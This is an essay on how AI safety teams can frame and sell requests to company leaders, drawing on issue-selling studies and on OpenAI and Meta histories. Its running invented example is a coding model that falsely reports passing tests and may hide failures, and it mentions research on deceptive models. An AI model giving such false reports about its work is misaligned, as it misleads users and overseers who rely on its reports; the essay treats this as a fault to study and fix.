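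The study can't show which frame is best. People who volunteer as champions may differ from those who tried once and gave up, and the tactics used in successful attempts did not necessarily cause the success. Sixteen years later, Alt and Craig wrote in *Selling Issues with Solutions* (2016) that research had shown sellers using both business and moral arguments, but was inconclusive about when either helped them succeed.

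Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals*, compared economic and moral arguments in three field surveys and an experiment with an imagined scenario. They concluded that moral language influenced managers more, especially when the seller tied it to the organisation's values or mission.

The University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money* (2019) describes three of the samples. In one survey of 141 working adults, almost half had raised a social issue with management. They reported most success when they had used moral arguments and presented the issue as a good fit with the organisation's mission. This result seems to rest on about 70 people.

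Another survey covered 88 pairs of employees and managers. The employees described their arguments, and the managers rated the employees' persuasiveness and the organisation's response. This is stronger evidence because the employees were not judging their own success. Moral language that fitted the mission again went with more support. Economic language was less effective, and so was moral language alone. Mayer warned that moral language with no link to the organisation's values might backfire by making the issue look irrelevant to its main business.

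In the third sample, the result was reversed, and economic framing did better than moral framing. Researchers asked 170 adults to imagine supervising an employee at a manufacturing company who had proposed a green technology. Mayer suggested that participants may have answered according to how they thought managers ought to decide. That may be right, but real managers can hold the same belief about their jobs. But Mayer and colleagues state in their abstract that their experiment supported the main hypothesis, so the university's summary may describe a different comparison.

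The effect was also modest in earlier work. Mayer reported in 2016 that, across five studies, the business case had no effect and the moral case helped only sometimes, most strongly when it fitted the organization's mission. His chart of selling effectiveness runs only from 5 to 6, so the differences it shows are less than one point on the rating scale.

Mayer and colleagues also found that the combination worked because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing, rather than because the appeal inspired them to do good. Leaders may start to avoid a safety team that relies on guilt in every budget round.

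In these samples, a seller counted as successful if a manager gave time, money, other resources or attention, so an hour's discussion could count as success, as could a budget. Neither the surveys nor the experiment shows that moral language can persuade a chief executive to grant the $5 million of compute in the invented request. The issues studied included the environment, health care and poverty, which were often separate from what the company sold. By contrast, deceptive reports by a model about its tests are a product fault, so an AI company's leaders have a commercial reason to care even without a moral argument.

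The condition about mission may be easier to meet at an AI company. OpenAI's founding documents made benefiting humanity a legal duty, according to a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026). But OpenAI no longer mentions safety among its most significant activities on its US tax disclosure form. A seller should therefore quote values that leaders still use. Scott Sonenshein, who co-wrote the 2019 study, advises sellers to listen to what their company says about its values, both internally and publicly, according to Rice Business.

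### What OpenAI's leaders have said they respond to

For the same April 2026 article, Farrow and Marantz asked Sam Altman about safety. "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff," he said. He insisted that safety was still a priority, but when pressed for specifics he said only that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Tech Brew gives the same wording, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him as saying his vibes "don't really fit".

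The Decoder took the remark as explaining why so many safety researchers had left OpenAI. Altman's words don't go that far, but they do suggest that a memo to him should begin with the false reports that customers see and leave the older safety community's vocabulary for later. An OpenAI representative reacted similarly, replying "That's not, like, a thing" when the reporters asked to interview researchers working on "existential safety".

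A chief executive's statements to a journalist are weak evidence of what he will fund, and Altman's position has changed more than once. In 2015 he wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. By late September 2026, five months after the "vibes" remark, he had joined calls for AI companies to slow down.

The New Yorker article also describes two older cases of people at OpenAI objecting on grounds of mission or morality. In 2019 Dario Amodei, then a safety leader at the company, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. The top demand was to preserve a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that was closer to building advanced AI safely. Altman agreed, but Amodei later found that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with such a rival. When he confronted Altman,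 Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman doesn't remember this. By Amodei's account, appealing to the mission got Altman to agree but did not protect the promise.

The other case concerned a plan to make countries compete to fund OpenAI. Executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, said losing staff always weighed more with Altman than the danger of causing a war between great powers. Brockman has said he was not serious about the plan. If Hedley is right, a safety team could also frame an issue in terms of its effect on recruitment and retention, which leaders can check against resignations.

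Greg Brockman's September 2026 remarks are more encouraging for a team that wants compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he described safety, security, alignment and capability as "requirements", each with its own standards. He also sees safety and alignment as a growing bottleneck, so a team can argue that its work would help the company move faster. The invented request is for 12,000 chip-weeks. A cluster of 100,000 chips, roughly the size OpenAI used to train Astra, would supply that in about 20 hours. If the unexplained fault would hold up a run of that size for even one day, studying it would use less chip time than the delay would waste.

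Brockman also repeated a common saying in cybersecurity, that offence is a technology problem and defence is a political one, because defenders have to win over the chief executive and other leaders. He recommended that every company treat the threat of AI-assisted hacking as a "proactive incident" and respond as if the attack had already happened. OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. A safety team could use the "proactive incident" label for a harm that has not yet occurred.

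His interviewer asked why OpenAI had not done this sooner, since it had said in February that models with strong hacking skills were arriving. Brockman replied that engineers had built a more secure test environment early in the year, and that weaker models would have made less progress on the rest of the work. But OpenAI made the larger shift only after the Hugging Face break-in, so its leaders may have been receptive in September more because of the incident than because of any frame.

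Brockman had cared about AI safety long before then. He told Stratechery that he ran a weekly reading group on it at the payments company Stripe before he co-founded OpenAI, so a mission argument may appeal to him personally. But an argument about preventing delay would fit both the September interview and his December memo on revenue.

### Whether alignment is now a product feature

Brockman presented alignment as a product feature, calling Astra "our most aligned model yet" while describing what was new about it. Altman had already described alignment in similar terms. In a 2025 blog post, as Farrow and Marantz read it, he accepted that alignment was unsolved but compared the problem to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram.

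An OpenAI employee who works on alignment and posts under the name roon disputes that the company has given up its older concerns. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, roon wrote that the alignment team is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". Roon thinks its work addresses long-term dangers as much as the company's earlier superalignment team did. That work includes looking for deceptive behaviour, training models to confess what they did wrong, and supervising their written reasoning. The invented coding fault would belong in that programme, and customers would also complain about it.

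Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, told the New Yorker that the 2023 announcement of the team, which warned of human extinction, was "a pretty effective retention tool". By his account, framing the safety programme around extinction also helped OpenAI keep employees.

Neither man was describing how alignment staff pitch their work to leaders today. Roon has an interest in defending his own team and gave no figures, and Leike was talking about 2023. Mowshowitz, who does not work at OpenAI, calls most of the current work "mundane alignment" because it improves present and near-future models in the hope that the methods will carry over to much more capable ones. He also thinks OpenAI should spend more on alignment for commercial reasons alone. If he is right, alignment teams could use product arguments to justify more compute than they now get, though framing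 the work in business terms may also do harm.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that alignment has become a release requirement there as well as a selling point. A requirement puts a safety team in a stronger position, because leaders can trade one feature for another but must meet a requirement before launch. In the invented case, a release standard for honest reporting would make the team's work necessary for shipping the next model. The wording of the standard would determine how much compute the team gets. If the standard requires only fewer false reports, the checking program may satisfy it, and the 12 training runs will still lack a budget. The standard would justify those runs only if it required evidence of why the model made the false reports.

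## What is lost when safety is presented as a business or reputation issue

A business case can win a safety team chips, staff and a place in the release process. It may also carry five costs:

1. Staff never raise concerns that have no business case.
2. Leaders withdraw support when the business case reverses.
3. Visible, embarrassing harms displace severe but unlikely ones.
4. Sellers say things in public that they do not privately believe.
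5. Staff and outsiders come to read safety claims as marketing.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had a team whose history bears on most of these costs.

### How Facebook's Responsible AI team came to work on bias

In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero had led much of the machine-learning work that decided which advertisements and posts people saw. Hao (2021) told the team's story in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, based on interviews with Quiñonero, Facebook executives, and current and former employees.

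The team began in April 2018 with five people and later became part of a larger group called Responsible AI. At first its members considered a wide range of problems. One proposal was to use software to find comments expressing extreme views and hide them unless a reader chose to see them. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or backing for work that did not help Facebook grow. The team received few resources, and many of its ideas did not advance.

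In late August 2018, President Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that Facebook was biased against conservatives. In Hao's account, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, saw a threat to growth, because conservative users might leave and a Republican government might regulate the company. Three weeks later he met with Quiñonero for the first time since the team began. He wanted to know what it had learned about AI bias, in which an algorithm treats some groups worse than others. Bias became the team's top priority, and Quiñonero got more money and staff.

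The work was valuable because Facebook was running thousands of models and had measured almost none of them for bias. A few months later, the US housing department accused the company of using traits such as race to decide who saw housing advertisements. Quiñonero's team developed Fairness Flow, a tool that compares a model's accuracy across groups of users. But product teams did not have to use it, and their pay still depended on growth and engagement, meaning how much people click, comment and share.

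Facebook's researchers had meanwhile found problems whose fixes would hurt the business more. According to a 2016 internal presentation, the company's recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. A task force set up in 2017 found that reducing political polarisation would reduce engagement, and most of its proposals did not go ahead. Facebook never gave its Responsible AI team a mandate to work on the recommendation systems. Hao argues that leaders backed the work on bias because it helped them avoid regulation, and held back work on misinformation because it would have slowed growth.

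Even the word "fairness" came to mean different things inside Facebook. Responsible AI's guidelines said that if conservatives posted more misinformation, a fair detector should flag more conservative posts, and the same went for liberals. Members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a vice president, instead required that detectors affect conservatives no more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that these policy staff had blocked a medical misinformation detector for this reason.

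### Facebook's reply and the team's end

Facebook denied working on bias to protect growth or prepare for regulation. A spokesperson told Hao that it built the team "because it was the right thing to do", and that work on misinformation was spread among the teams with the relevant expertise. Kaplan's spokesperson said that journalists had mischaracterised individual cases and that these did not form a pattern. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, called Hao's article "full of factual errors", according to The Next Web (2021). He blamed cable news and talk radio for polarisation in America, and pointed to the systems Facebook had built to detect hate speech in many languages.

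MIT Technology Review corrected a line in its article suggesting that Kaplan himself had used Fairness Flow. Facebook later defended itself more generally in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), a response to separate newspaper reports. It argued that some of the fixes researchers propose have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. This is a fair point, since rejecting a proposal does not by itself show a commercial motive. But in its statement to Hao about the bias work, the company disputed why leaders had backed it, not that the team had grown after the September meeting.

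Quiñonero left in 2021, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. By October 2023 Meta's Responsible AI team had shrunk from nearly 40 people to about 25 and had turned towards legal compliance. One insider said its job was to make sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again", according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost, Responsible AI Team Shrinks*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting. Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI group, called the change reasonable.

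In November 2023 Meta broke up the team and moved most of its members to generative AI, Kaur reported for Reuters, citing The Information. Meta did not immediately comment to Reuters. Michael Bennett, an outside observer and responsible AI specialist at Northeastern University, suggested to TechTarget that the team may have brought in too little revenue, or that Meta may have wanted to redistribute its members.

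### Concerns that never reach a leader

A safety team member who expects leaders to ask for a business case will check whether each concern has one before she writes a memo. If she can't find a commercial reason, she may keep the concern to herself. Leaders then never have to refuse it, so they may believe they are more supportive of safety work than they are.

Suppose a safety team has 12 concerns but raises only the seven it can make a business case for, and leaders approve five. The leaders will remember agreeing to 71% of the team's requests, but they have acted on only 42% of its concerns.

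In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) found signs of this self-censorship in technology companies. They did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics in their companies or had made it a personal mission. All had worked at firms with more than 1,000 employees and a substantial presence in California. The researchers concluded that these staff often limit their own efforts to what they think the market will allow. A senior research leader told them that people won't follow an ethics process they see as a roadblock with no value, because nobody makes them do it.

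The pressure at Facebook was more personal. Hao reported that employees' performance reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop the ones that met resistance from leaders. Those projects had at least reached a leader, but concerns that never do are much harder to count, and we cannot tell from 17 interviews how common they are.

### Support that ends with the business case

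A leader who funds safety work because it protects revenue has a reason to stop when the work no longer protects it. Revenue may fall, or a threatened law may fail to pass. The commercial claim may also be wrong. For example, Harvard Business Review's *Getting Serious About Diversity* (2020) argued that studies linking racial diversity to better financial results do not hold up, and that companies' lack of progress suggests executives never found the business case very convincing.

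A safety team takes a similar risk when it predicts that an honest coding model will win customers. If a rival's less honest model sells better, the prediction is wrong, but users still receive false reports. OpenAI's December 2026 instruction to plan around six months would also leave little time for such a prediction to come true.

Meta and Microsoft have both cut ethics teams while reducing costs. In September 2022, as its share price and profits fell, Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation, a separate group that looked for ethical problems in its products, according to Fortune (2022). Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the company's AI work, and said that it was increasing its overall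 investment in responsibility.

These cuts are weak evidence about framing. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people at the time, and a team that had relied on moral arguments might have been cut sooner. Evidence on diversity programmes is a closer match. According to Glyphy's *Why the ‘business case’ for diversity isn’t working*, when an organisation's performance falls, people who believe in the business case for these programmes are more likely to favour dropping investment in them. This is a second-hand report on a different subject, but it describes the mechanism at issue here.

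### Embarrassing harms ahead of severe ones

A company's shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, but harm to everyone else has no such limit. Ranking risks by what they would cost the company can therefore put them in the wrong order.

One hypothetical fault has a 50% chance this year of causing a scandal that would cost the company $40 million and its users $10 million. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would destroy the $100 billion company and cost the rest of the world $5 trillion.

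| Fault | Expected loss to the company | Expected loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Likely scandal | $20 million | $5 million |
| Unlikely catastrophe | $10 million | $500 million |

A leader who looks only at the company's losses will deal with the scandal first, even though the catastrophe is 100 times worse for everyone else.

Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies focus on public calamities and copy one another's responses, so a whole industry can end up with the same blind spots. Firms seldom discuss products they decided not to launch, so others can learn little from the harms avoided. One engineer said that in some cases the appearance of effort mattered more than results.

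Metcalf and colleagues also drew on Diane Vaughan's research into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan found that engineers and managers at NASA followed their risk procedures responsibly but still came to treat repeated warning signs as normal. Metcalf and colleagues added that NASA at least had a clear idea of which risks were intolerable, while technology companies did not. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has since partly changed that.

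At Facebook, leaders strongly backed a project to detect users who might be about to livestream their own suicide. It fended off bad press and barely affected engagement. A former AI researcher told Hao it was "more of a PR stunt", because a few seconds of video give a model too little information. Facebook replied that the project had identified people at risk and led to more wellness checks, but it published no accuracy figures. The researcher's team had proposed showing less depressing material to users with possible signs of depression, which would have reduced engagement. He said leaders hesitated. A spokesperson could find no record of that proposal.

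The Facebook case suggests that leaders prefer problems that are cheap to fix and whose fixes make them look good. It doesn't show that a business frame also leads them to neglect rare catastrophes, because neither depression nor misinformation was an unlikely harm. That claim is an inference from the arithmetic.

### The gap between memos and private beliefs

Sonenshein (2006), in *Crafting social issues at work*, tested whether people describe social issues differently in public and in private. He asked MBA students to choose an issue that mattered to them and give their private reasons for caring about it. Half then read about a company that embraced social responsibility, and half about one that avoided it. Each student wrote a memo urging a boss, peer or subordinate at that company to care about the issue.

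*From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (Conner, 2007) reports that students' memos contained more economic reasons and fewer reasons based on values than their private statements did. The shift was larger when students wrote to a boss or to the company that avoided social responsibility. Sonenshein calls adding economic reasons "embellishing" and removing values "subtracting". *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society* (Rice Business) explains that the gap between private and public reasons narrows as the seller gains power, so a head of research could state openly a fear that a new evaluator would present as lost sales.

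The reasons left out of a pitch matter most after the leader agrees to it. If the researcher in the invented coding case writes only about customer complaints and omits her fear of what a later model might hide, the head of product can fund the checking program and reasonably conclude that the team has what it wanted. Sonenshein acknowledged to Conner that organisations may not recognise the true reasons behind their actions, and that people may feel anxious about saying one thing while believing another.

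He still thought the skill was worth having, and concluded that people who adapt their arguments can bring about change even in unwelcoming companies. The experiment gives that conclusion little support, because it measured what students wrote to an imaginary colleague, not whether a real manager would have acted on the memo.

### Safety claims that sound like marketing

People tend to discount a statement when the speaker profits from their believing it. Georgeac and Rattan (2023) tested a related effect in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*. They compared statements that justify diversity by its benefits to the company (the business case) with statements that call it the right thing to do (the fairness case). After surveying what large American companies say about diversity, they ran five experiments with the people such statements are meant to attract.

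| Study | Sample | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fortune 500 companies' statements | 410 | The business case was far more common |
| 2 | LGBTQ+ professionals | 151 | The business case lowered expected belonging, and with it interest in joining |
| 3 | STEM job seekers | 371 | The same effect among women, but not men |
| 4 | Women in STEM | 509 | The same effect, explained by fear of stereotyping |
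| 5 | African American students | 480 | Lower belonging than after the fairness case or a control statement |
| 6 | African American and white participants | 1,019 | Repeated study 5's result with a minimal change of wording |

Georgeac and Rattan report in *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity* that, in the first study, 78% of Fortune 500 companies made the business case and fewer than 5% made the fairness case. Results for majority groups were inconsistent. Some experiments included a company that stated its commitment to diversity without giving a reason, and that version did best. Georgeac told Time that the fairness case did about half as much harm as the business case. She also described a separate experiment in which women gave worse practice interviews for consulting jobs after reading the business case. The interviewers did not know which statement each woman had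 read.

These results transfer poorly to AI safety. The participants feared that an employer would judge them by stereotypes about their group, and a safety researcher has no such fear when a company says that safe models sell. The experiments also measured whether job seekers expected to belong, not whether they thought the company was sincere. But the results show that a reason chosen to please one audience can put off another that the programme needs. A company could also follow the version that did best by stating that it won't release a model that fails a given test, without adding that this is good for business.

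The technology industry offers more direct evidence of doubts about sincerity. An ethics consultant admitted to Metcalf and colleagues that companies' displays of concern can look like "ethics-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who collaborates with Facebook, told Hao that the company does just enough to put out a press release. Hao's dealings with Facebook may help explain such doubts. Its AI communications director had invited her to look more closely at its AI work and arranged her access to Quiñonero. She wrote in The Next Web that the company also timed a fairness paper to appear alongside her article.

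### Which costs have appeared at AI developers

What happened at Facebook is only a partial guide to OpenAI and Anthropic. Facebook was an AI developer, but its models mainly ranked posts and advertisements for users who paid nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models directly, and their leaders talk openly about catastrophe.

| Cost | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns go unraised | Partly observed | Facebook staff dropped projects that leaders resisted; the rest comes from interviews across the technology industry |
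| Support disappears | Cuts observed, cause inferred | Meta and Microsoft closed teams; the link to framing comes from diversity programmes |
| Severe harms lose out | Partly observed | Facebook put bias ahead of misinformation; the claim about rare catastrophes is inferred |
| Sellers hide their reasons | Inferred | An experiment with MBA students |
| Claims look like marketing | Observed | Critics and a former employee of Facebook; the effect on recruitment is inferred from diversity statements |

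When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had come second to products, which fits the worry about support. He later remarked that the company's 2023 warning of extinction had helped to retain staff. This complicates the worry about marketing, because it shows that people can suspect any framing that serves the company, even one that uses the language of mission and contains no business case.

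### The case for business framing

Before September 2018, Quiñonero's team had a broad mandate but little influence, and it started with only five people. Once its work suited Zuckerberg's needs, it was able to build a tool for measuring bias that engineers across the company could use. If the team had insisted on its original agenda, it might have stayed independent but had no effect.

Metcalf and colleagues criticize corporate ethics work but accept part of this argument. When staff describe ethics as a difficult but solvable technical problem, they can recruit the engineers and managers whose help they need. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Another pointed out that as companies mature, boards, senior executives and general counsels take an interest, and in some countries the law holds them liable. These leaders can change a company's procedures,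 while a sympathetic researcher usually can't.

The extra resources may also outweigh the distortion. Suppose a team could get 150 chips with a moral appeal, all for studying the risk that worries it most, or 1,000 chips with a product argument. If the team can use more than 150 of the 1,000 chips as it sees fit, the product argument lets it do more work on that risk and also repair the product.

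Customers may put pressure on a company that internal memos can't. A business that lets a model write its software needs to know whether the tests passed, and will pay more for a model whose reports it can trust. A former social-media executive told Metcalf and colleagues that companies will respond if people leave for services without the same flaws. That incentive remains after a sympathetic executive leaves. But it depends on customers being able to see the fault, so it helps less with a model that misbehaves only when no one is checking.

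A team can also use more than one frame. Mayer and colleagues found that moral language worked best when sellers tied it to the organisation's mission. A Harvard Business Review article rejected the simple business case for diversity but argued that a credible one was possible if leaders stopped putting shareholder returns first and also counted learning, innovation and equity as success. A safety memo can likewise start with customers and then say plainly what else the researchers fear, which would remove the gap that Sonenshein measured.

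Moral language can also hurt the person who uses it. Sonenshein's students cut their values-based reasons most when writing to a boss or to an unsympathetic company, presumably because they expected those readers to think less of them. One ethics specialist told Metcalf and colleagues in an interview that engineers had tried to troll her on Twitter. A researcher who gets a reputation for preaching over a minor fault may be ignored when she finds a serious one. The size of this penalty is unclear, and surveys by Mayer and colleagues suggest that employees may overestimate it.

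This defence depends largely on whether a team can use the resources it wins to work on the risks that worry it. The 1,000-chip calculation fails if the head of product grants the chips for a specific fix and checks how the team used them. Facebook's leaders gave Quiñonero more money with a clear priority attached, and work on bias took over the team. A team that presents safety as a business issue should therefore try to get part of the grant with no specified purpose, and settle this before the work starts.

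### Signs that a frame has begun to change the work

A team can watch for drift if it ranks its concerns by severity before anyone considers who might pay for them, and dates the list. Several things would then suggest that the frame is steering the work:

- The most severe concerns on the list have not appeared in any request for two quarters, and nobody has found evidence that they matter less.
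- A growing share of the team's chip-hours goes to problems that customers, lawyers or journalists raised first.
- Projects end when the complaints stop, although nobody has found the cause.
- A central word has changed its meaning. "Aligned" might come to mean "draws few complaints", much as "fairness" came to mean equal effects on conservatives and liberals.
- A new colleague who reads only the team's memos cannot say why its members think the work matters.
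- The company cites the team's tools in public, but product teams remain free to ignore them.
- The team can't name a project that it would defend if the commercial reason disappeared tomorrow.

Some of these changes can have innocent causes. A team may drop a concern because an experiment showed that it was mistaken, or take up a customer's complaint because it revealed something new. The team should record the reason for each change at the time, since a year later it will be hard to tell whether it dropped a concern because it learned that the risk was smaller or because nobody would fund the work.

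## Building support: solutions, sponsors and channels

Once a safety team has chosen a frame, it has to get its request to the right leader and find people who will back it. The standard study of how sellers do this is *Moves That Matter* (2001), by Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and two colleagues. It examined 82 accounts from 42 middle managers at a non-profit hospital, who described successful and unsuccessful attempts to draw top managers' attention to an issue, such as an outdated practice, a budget or the safety of patients and staff.

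According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, the researchers sorted what the managers did into three groups of moves:

- Packaging moves shape the issue itself. A manager might set it out as a business plan, or connect it to another issue or to a goal that leaders already accept.
- Involvement moves bring in peers and superiors, through formal or informal processes.
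- Process moves include using formal channels, studying the issue before raising it, and deciding when to persist and when to bring in others.

In the invented case of the coding model that hides failed tests, the team could write a costed plan for its 12 training runs and tie it to an accepted goal, such as reducing the time customers spend checking the model's work. It could recruit an engineer from the coding product, who sees failed tests every day. It should also read a few hundred job logs before asking for anything, because leaders will first want to know whether the fault is real.

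Dutton and colleagues studied managers' own theories of what works. The managers attributed success to packaging, involvement and timing, and to knowing the organisation well enough to carry out these moves. But they were explaining their own results from memory, and all of them worked at one hospital. A manager whose budget increase was approved may remember her careful business plan and forget that the director already wanted to spend the money. After a failure, she may blame bad timing. The study is therefore more useful as a list of things to try than as evidence of how much each one helps.

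### Informal groundwork before the formal pitch

In *The Construction of A Strategic Issue*, Vacquier, Garreau and Dameron (2024) argue that issue selling is less solitary and less rational than in the 1993 theory, where a seller shapes an issue and then presents it to leaders. They drew on interviews with 42 middle managers in nine sectors, including car making, energy, health care and theatre.

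Their sellers often began without a clear idea of what the issue was. They talked about parts of it over coffee, mostly with people they liked and trusted, and tried out different versions. These conversations also gave them facts they lacked. Later they drew in a wider circle of colleagues, subordinates with useful skills, and sometimes customers or suppliers. They presented a single account to the decision-maker only after this, usually with slides or a written note.

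Between the informal talks and the formal pitch, the sellers linked the issue to the interests of several people, showed why it mattered to the whole organisation, and added evidence such as figures or a customer's testimony.

One of the managers wanted his company to replace a system for processing data on energy use. Many people resisted because the company had been developing the existing system for ten years. He spent a long time discussing the idea informally and built up what he called a "first circle" of supporters, with outside consultants to help on technical points. He also had a demonstration that was already producing good results. By the time he presented the idea to the strategic committee, which had only a few minutes for each topic, other people were making the same case, and the company changed its plans.

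The team in the coding case could do the same before it approaches the chief scientist. A colleague who trained the model may remember that the false reports began after a particular change, which could reduce the number of runs the team needs.

Allies can also take an issue to meetings that the seller does not attend. One manager told Vacquier and colleagues that some people will defend an idea at higher levels even if they don't understand all of it. A sponsor does roughly the same for a safety team in a budget meeting. But a sponsor who only half understands the request may give up the part that matters most, so the team should tell the sponsor which part it can't do without.

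The same manager warned that a project disappears when its champion leaves unless very senior people have officially committed to it. OpenAI's superalignment team lost such a champion when Ilya Sutskever left. A team with a strong sponsor should therefore get its main decisions in writing and find a second sponsor while the first is still there.

Vacquier's issue sellers preferred to talk at first, partly because talking left no record, so they could test several versions without anyone comparing them. Later they wanted a dated document, because people tend to leave spoken requests unanswered and a document proves that somebody raised the issue before. A safety team can't safely start with talk alone. If its finding concerns a serious harm, the company would have no record that anybody knew. It would be better to write down the finding at once and keep only the proposal informal until it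 is ready.

This study has much the same weaknesses as the hospital study. The interviews were retrospective, and only the sellers described how leaders had reacted. Of the 42 attempts, 37 succeeded, and five failures are too few to show what unsuccessful sellers do differently. Issues classed as risks succeeded about as often as those classed as opportunities (18 of 19, against 19 of 22), so this sample gives sellers no reason to present a risk as an opportunity.

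### The penalty for challenging a leader

Some of the reluctance to speak up is justified. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared "challenging" voice, which seeks to change accepted policies or practices, with "supportive" voice, which defends them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies:

| Setting | Sample | Result for those who challenged |
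|---|---|---|
| Restaurant chain managers and their supervisors | 281 restaurants | Poorer performance ratings |
| Experiment with written descriptions of an employee | 45 MBA students and working professionals | Rated less loyal, more threatening and poorer performers; ideas less likely to be accepted |
| Experiment with teams planning a bookshop chain's supplies | 51 teams of four undergraduates | Lower ratings and less support for their ideas |

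The restaurant data alone could mean that weaker performers complain more. The experiment with written descriptions makes that explanation less likely, because participants saw only the descriptions and still rated the challenger lower. The penalty also applied to the idea, so even a safety researcher who doesn't care about her own standing has a reason to think about how she raises a concern.

However, these participants were judging ordinary employees, whereas a company hires safety staff partly to challenge it. Leaders may make allowances for safety staff as they do for auditors, but possibly only for the kinds of challenge they expected when they set up the team.

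A team can sometimes present a challenge to a plan as support for a policy that leaders have already approved. Instead of saying "we should delay this launch," it can say "our framework requires this test before launch, and we haven't run it." This works only if the policy covers the case, which is another reason to draft rules in quiet periods.

Speaking to the leader alone first may also help. Sofya Isaakyan and colleagues found that managers felt 30% less threatened by suggestions made one-on-one than by similar ones made in front of other employees, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How to Sell Your Ideas up the Chain of Command*. But a private talk should not replace the formal route, because a leader can turn down a private warning without anyone else finding out.

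The leader may also have chosen the thing that the seller wants to change. Ashford and Detert, in *Get the Boss to Buy In*, describe an engineering manager who wanted his company to adopt a safer and cheaper system for cleaning gas. His boss had selected the existing system only a year before. The engineer mentioned in his presentation that user reviews of the new technology had become available only in the past few months, and he compared the two systems using data from similar plants. His boss could then change course without admitting a mistake. An evaluator could do the same for a head of research who had approved a flawed training method, provided that the test that exposed the flaw really did not exist at the time.

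### Whether to bring a problem or a solution

Ashford and Detert advise sellers who raise a problem to suggest specific fixes, according to the University of Michigan. In *The four vital levers to sell your ideas internally*, White relays Ashford's similar advice to look for "sensible solutions", such as a small pilot or a copy of a programme that has already worked. The aim is to build enough support beforehand that the final decision is a simple sign-off. A busy leader can approve a fix in minutes, but has to find somebody to work on a problem that comes without one.

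*Selling Issues with Solutions* applies the idea to social issues that fit badly with a company's usual way of thinking. It argues that sellers can design solutions around the mix of goals held by the company and the particular leader. The proposal is theoretical, but it suits AI companies, where the same executive may care about revenue, scientific prestige and the founding mission.

The advice is hard for safety teams to follow, because they may discover a danger before anybody knows how to remove it. If leaders listen only to people with fixes, they will hear about shallow faults sooner than deep ones. Neel Nanda said in a September 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the standard way to fix a safety problem is to train the model on more examples of the right behaviour. Nanda, who ran Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a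 model works internally), said this often works, but he expects it to fail for deception. A team that had to name a fix for a deceptive model might therefore offer the standard one, and leaders would think they had dealt with the problem.

Under Detert and Ashford's advice, a seller who has no solution can propose a structured way of finding one. For a safety team, that usually means an experiment, so the team can offer its request for compute as the proposed solution. The request should state what question the experiment will answer, what it will cost, when the results will arrive and what leaders will be able to decide with them.

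The coding team could start with two of its 12 training runs, one that rewards the model for reporting success and one that rewards it only for reporting accurately. This pilot would use 2,000 chips for a week, or about 336,000 chip-hours. At the assumed $2.50 an hour, it would cost $840,000, a sixth of the full request. If the false reports disappear under the second reward, the first reward is the likely cause, and the team may need fewer of the remaining runs. If they persist, the model may have learned to hide failures, and both that possibility and the larger request deserve more attention. Two runs can differ by chance, so the pilot would not establish the cause, but it would help leaders decide whether to spend more.

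Leaders may fund the research to postpone a harder decision. They can approve the pilot, launch the product and say the matter is being studied. The team should therefore ask for a temporary safeguard along with the experiment. For example, leaders could bar the model from running long jobs without an independent check of its test logs until the results are in. When the possible harm is severe and no useful experiment exists, the team may have to ask leaders for a pause, which is also a specific proposal but costs far more than a pilot.

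### What staff report from inside AI companies

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about their work on responsible AI. Fourteen worked alone, and 11 volunteered for the work on top of their official jobs. Most described companies that acted only under outside pressure, such as damaging press coverage. Many said that colleagues could treat the subject as taboo, and one recalled that raising it led to the question "Whose job is this?"

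These people used several of the moves the hospital managers described. Some asked in decision-making meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative news organisation. One took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues to build support. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers, some of whom risked their careers, had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

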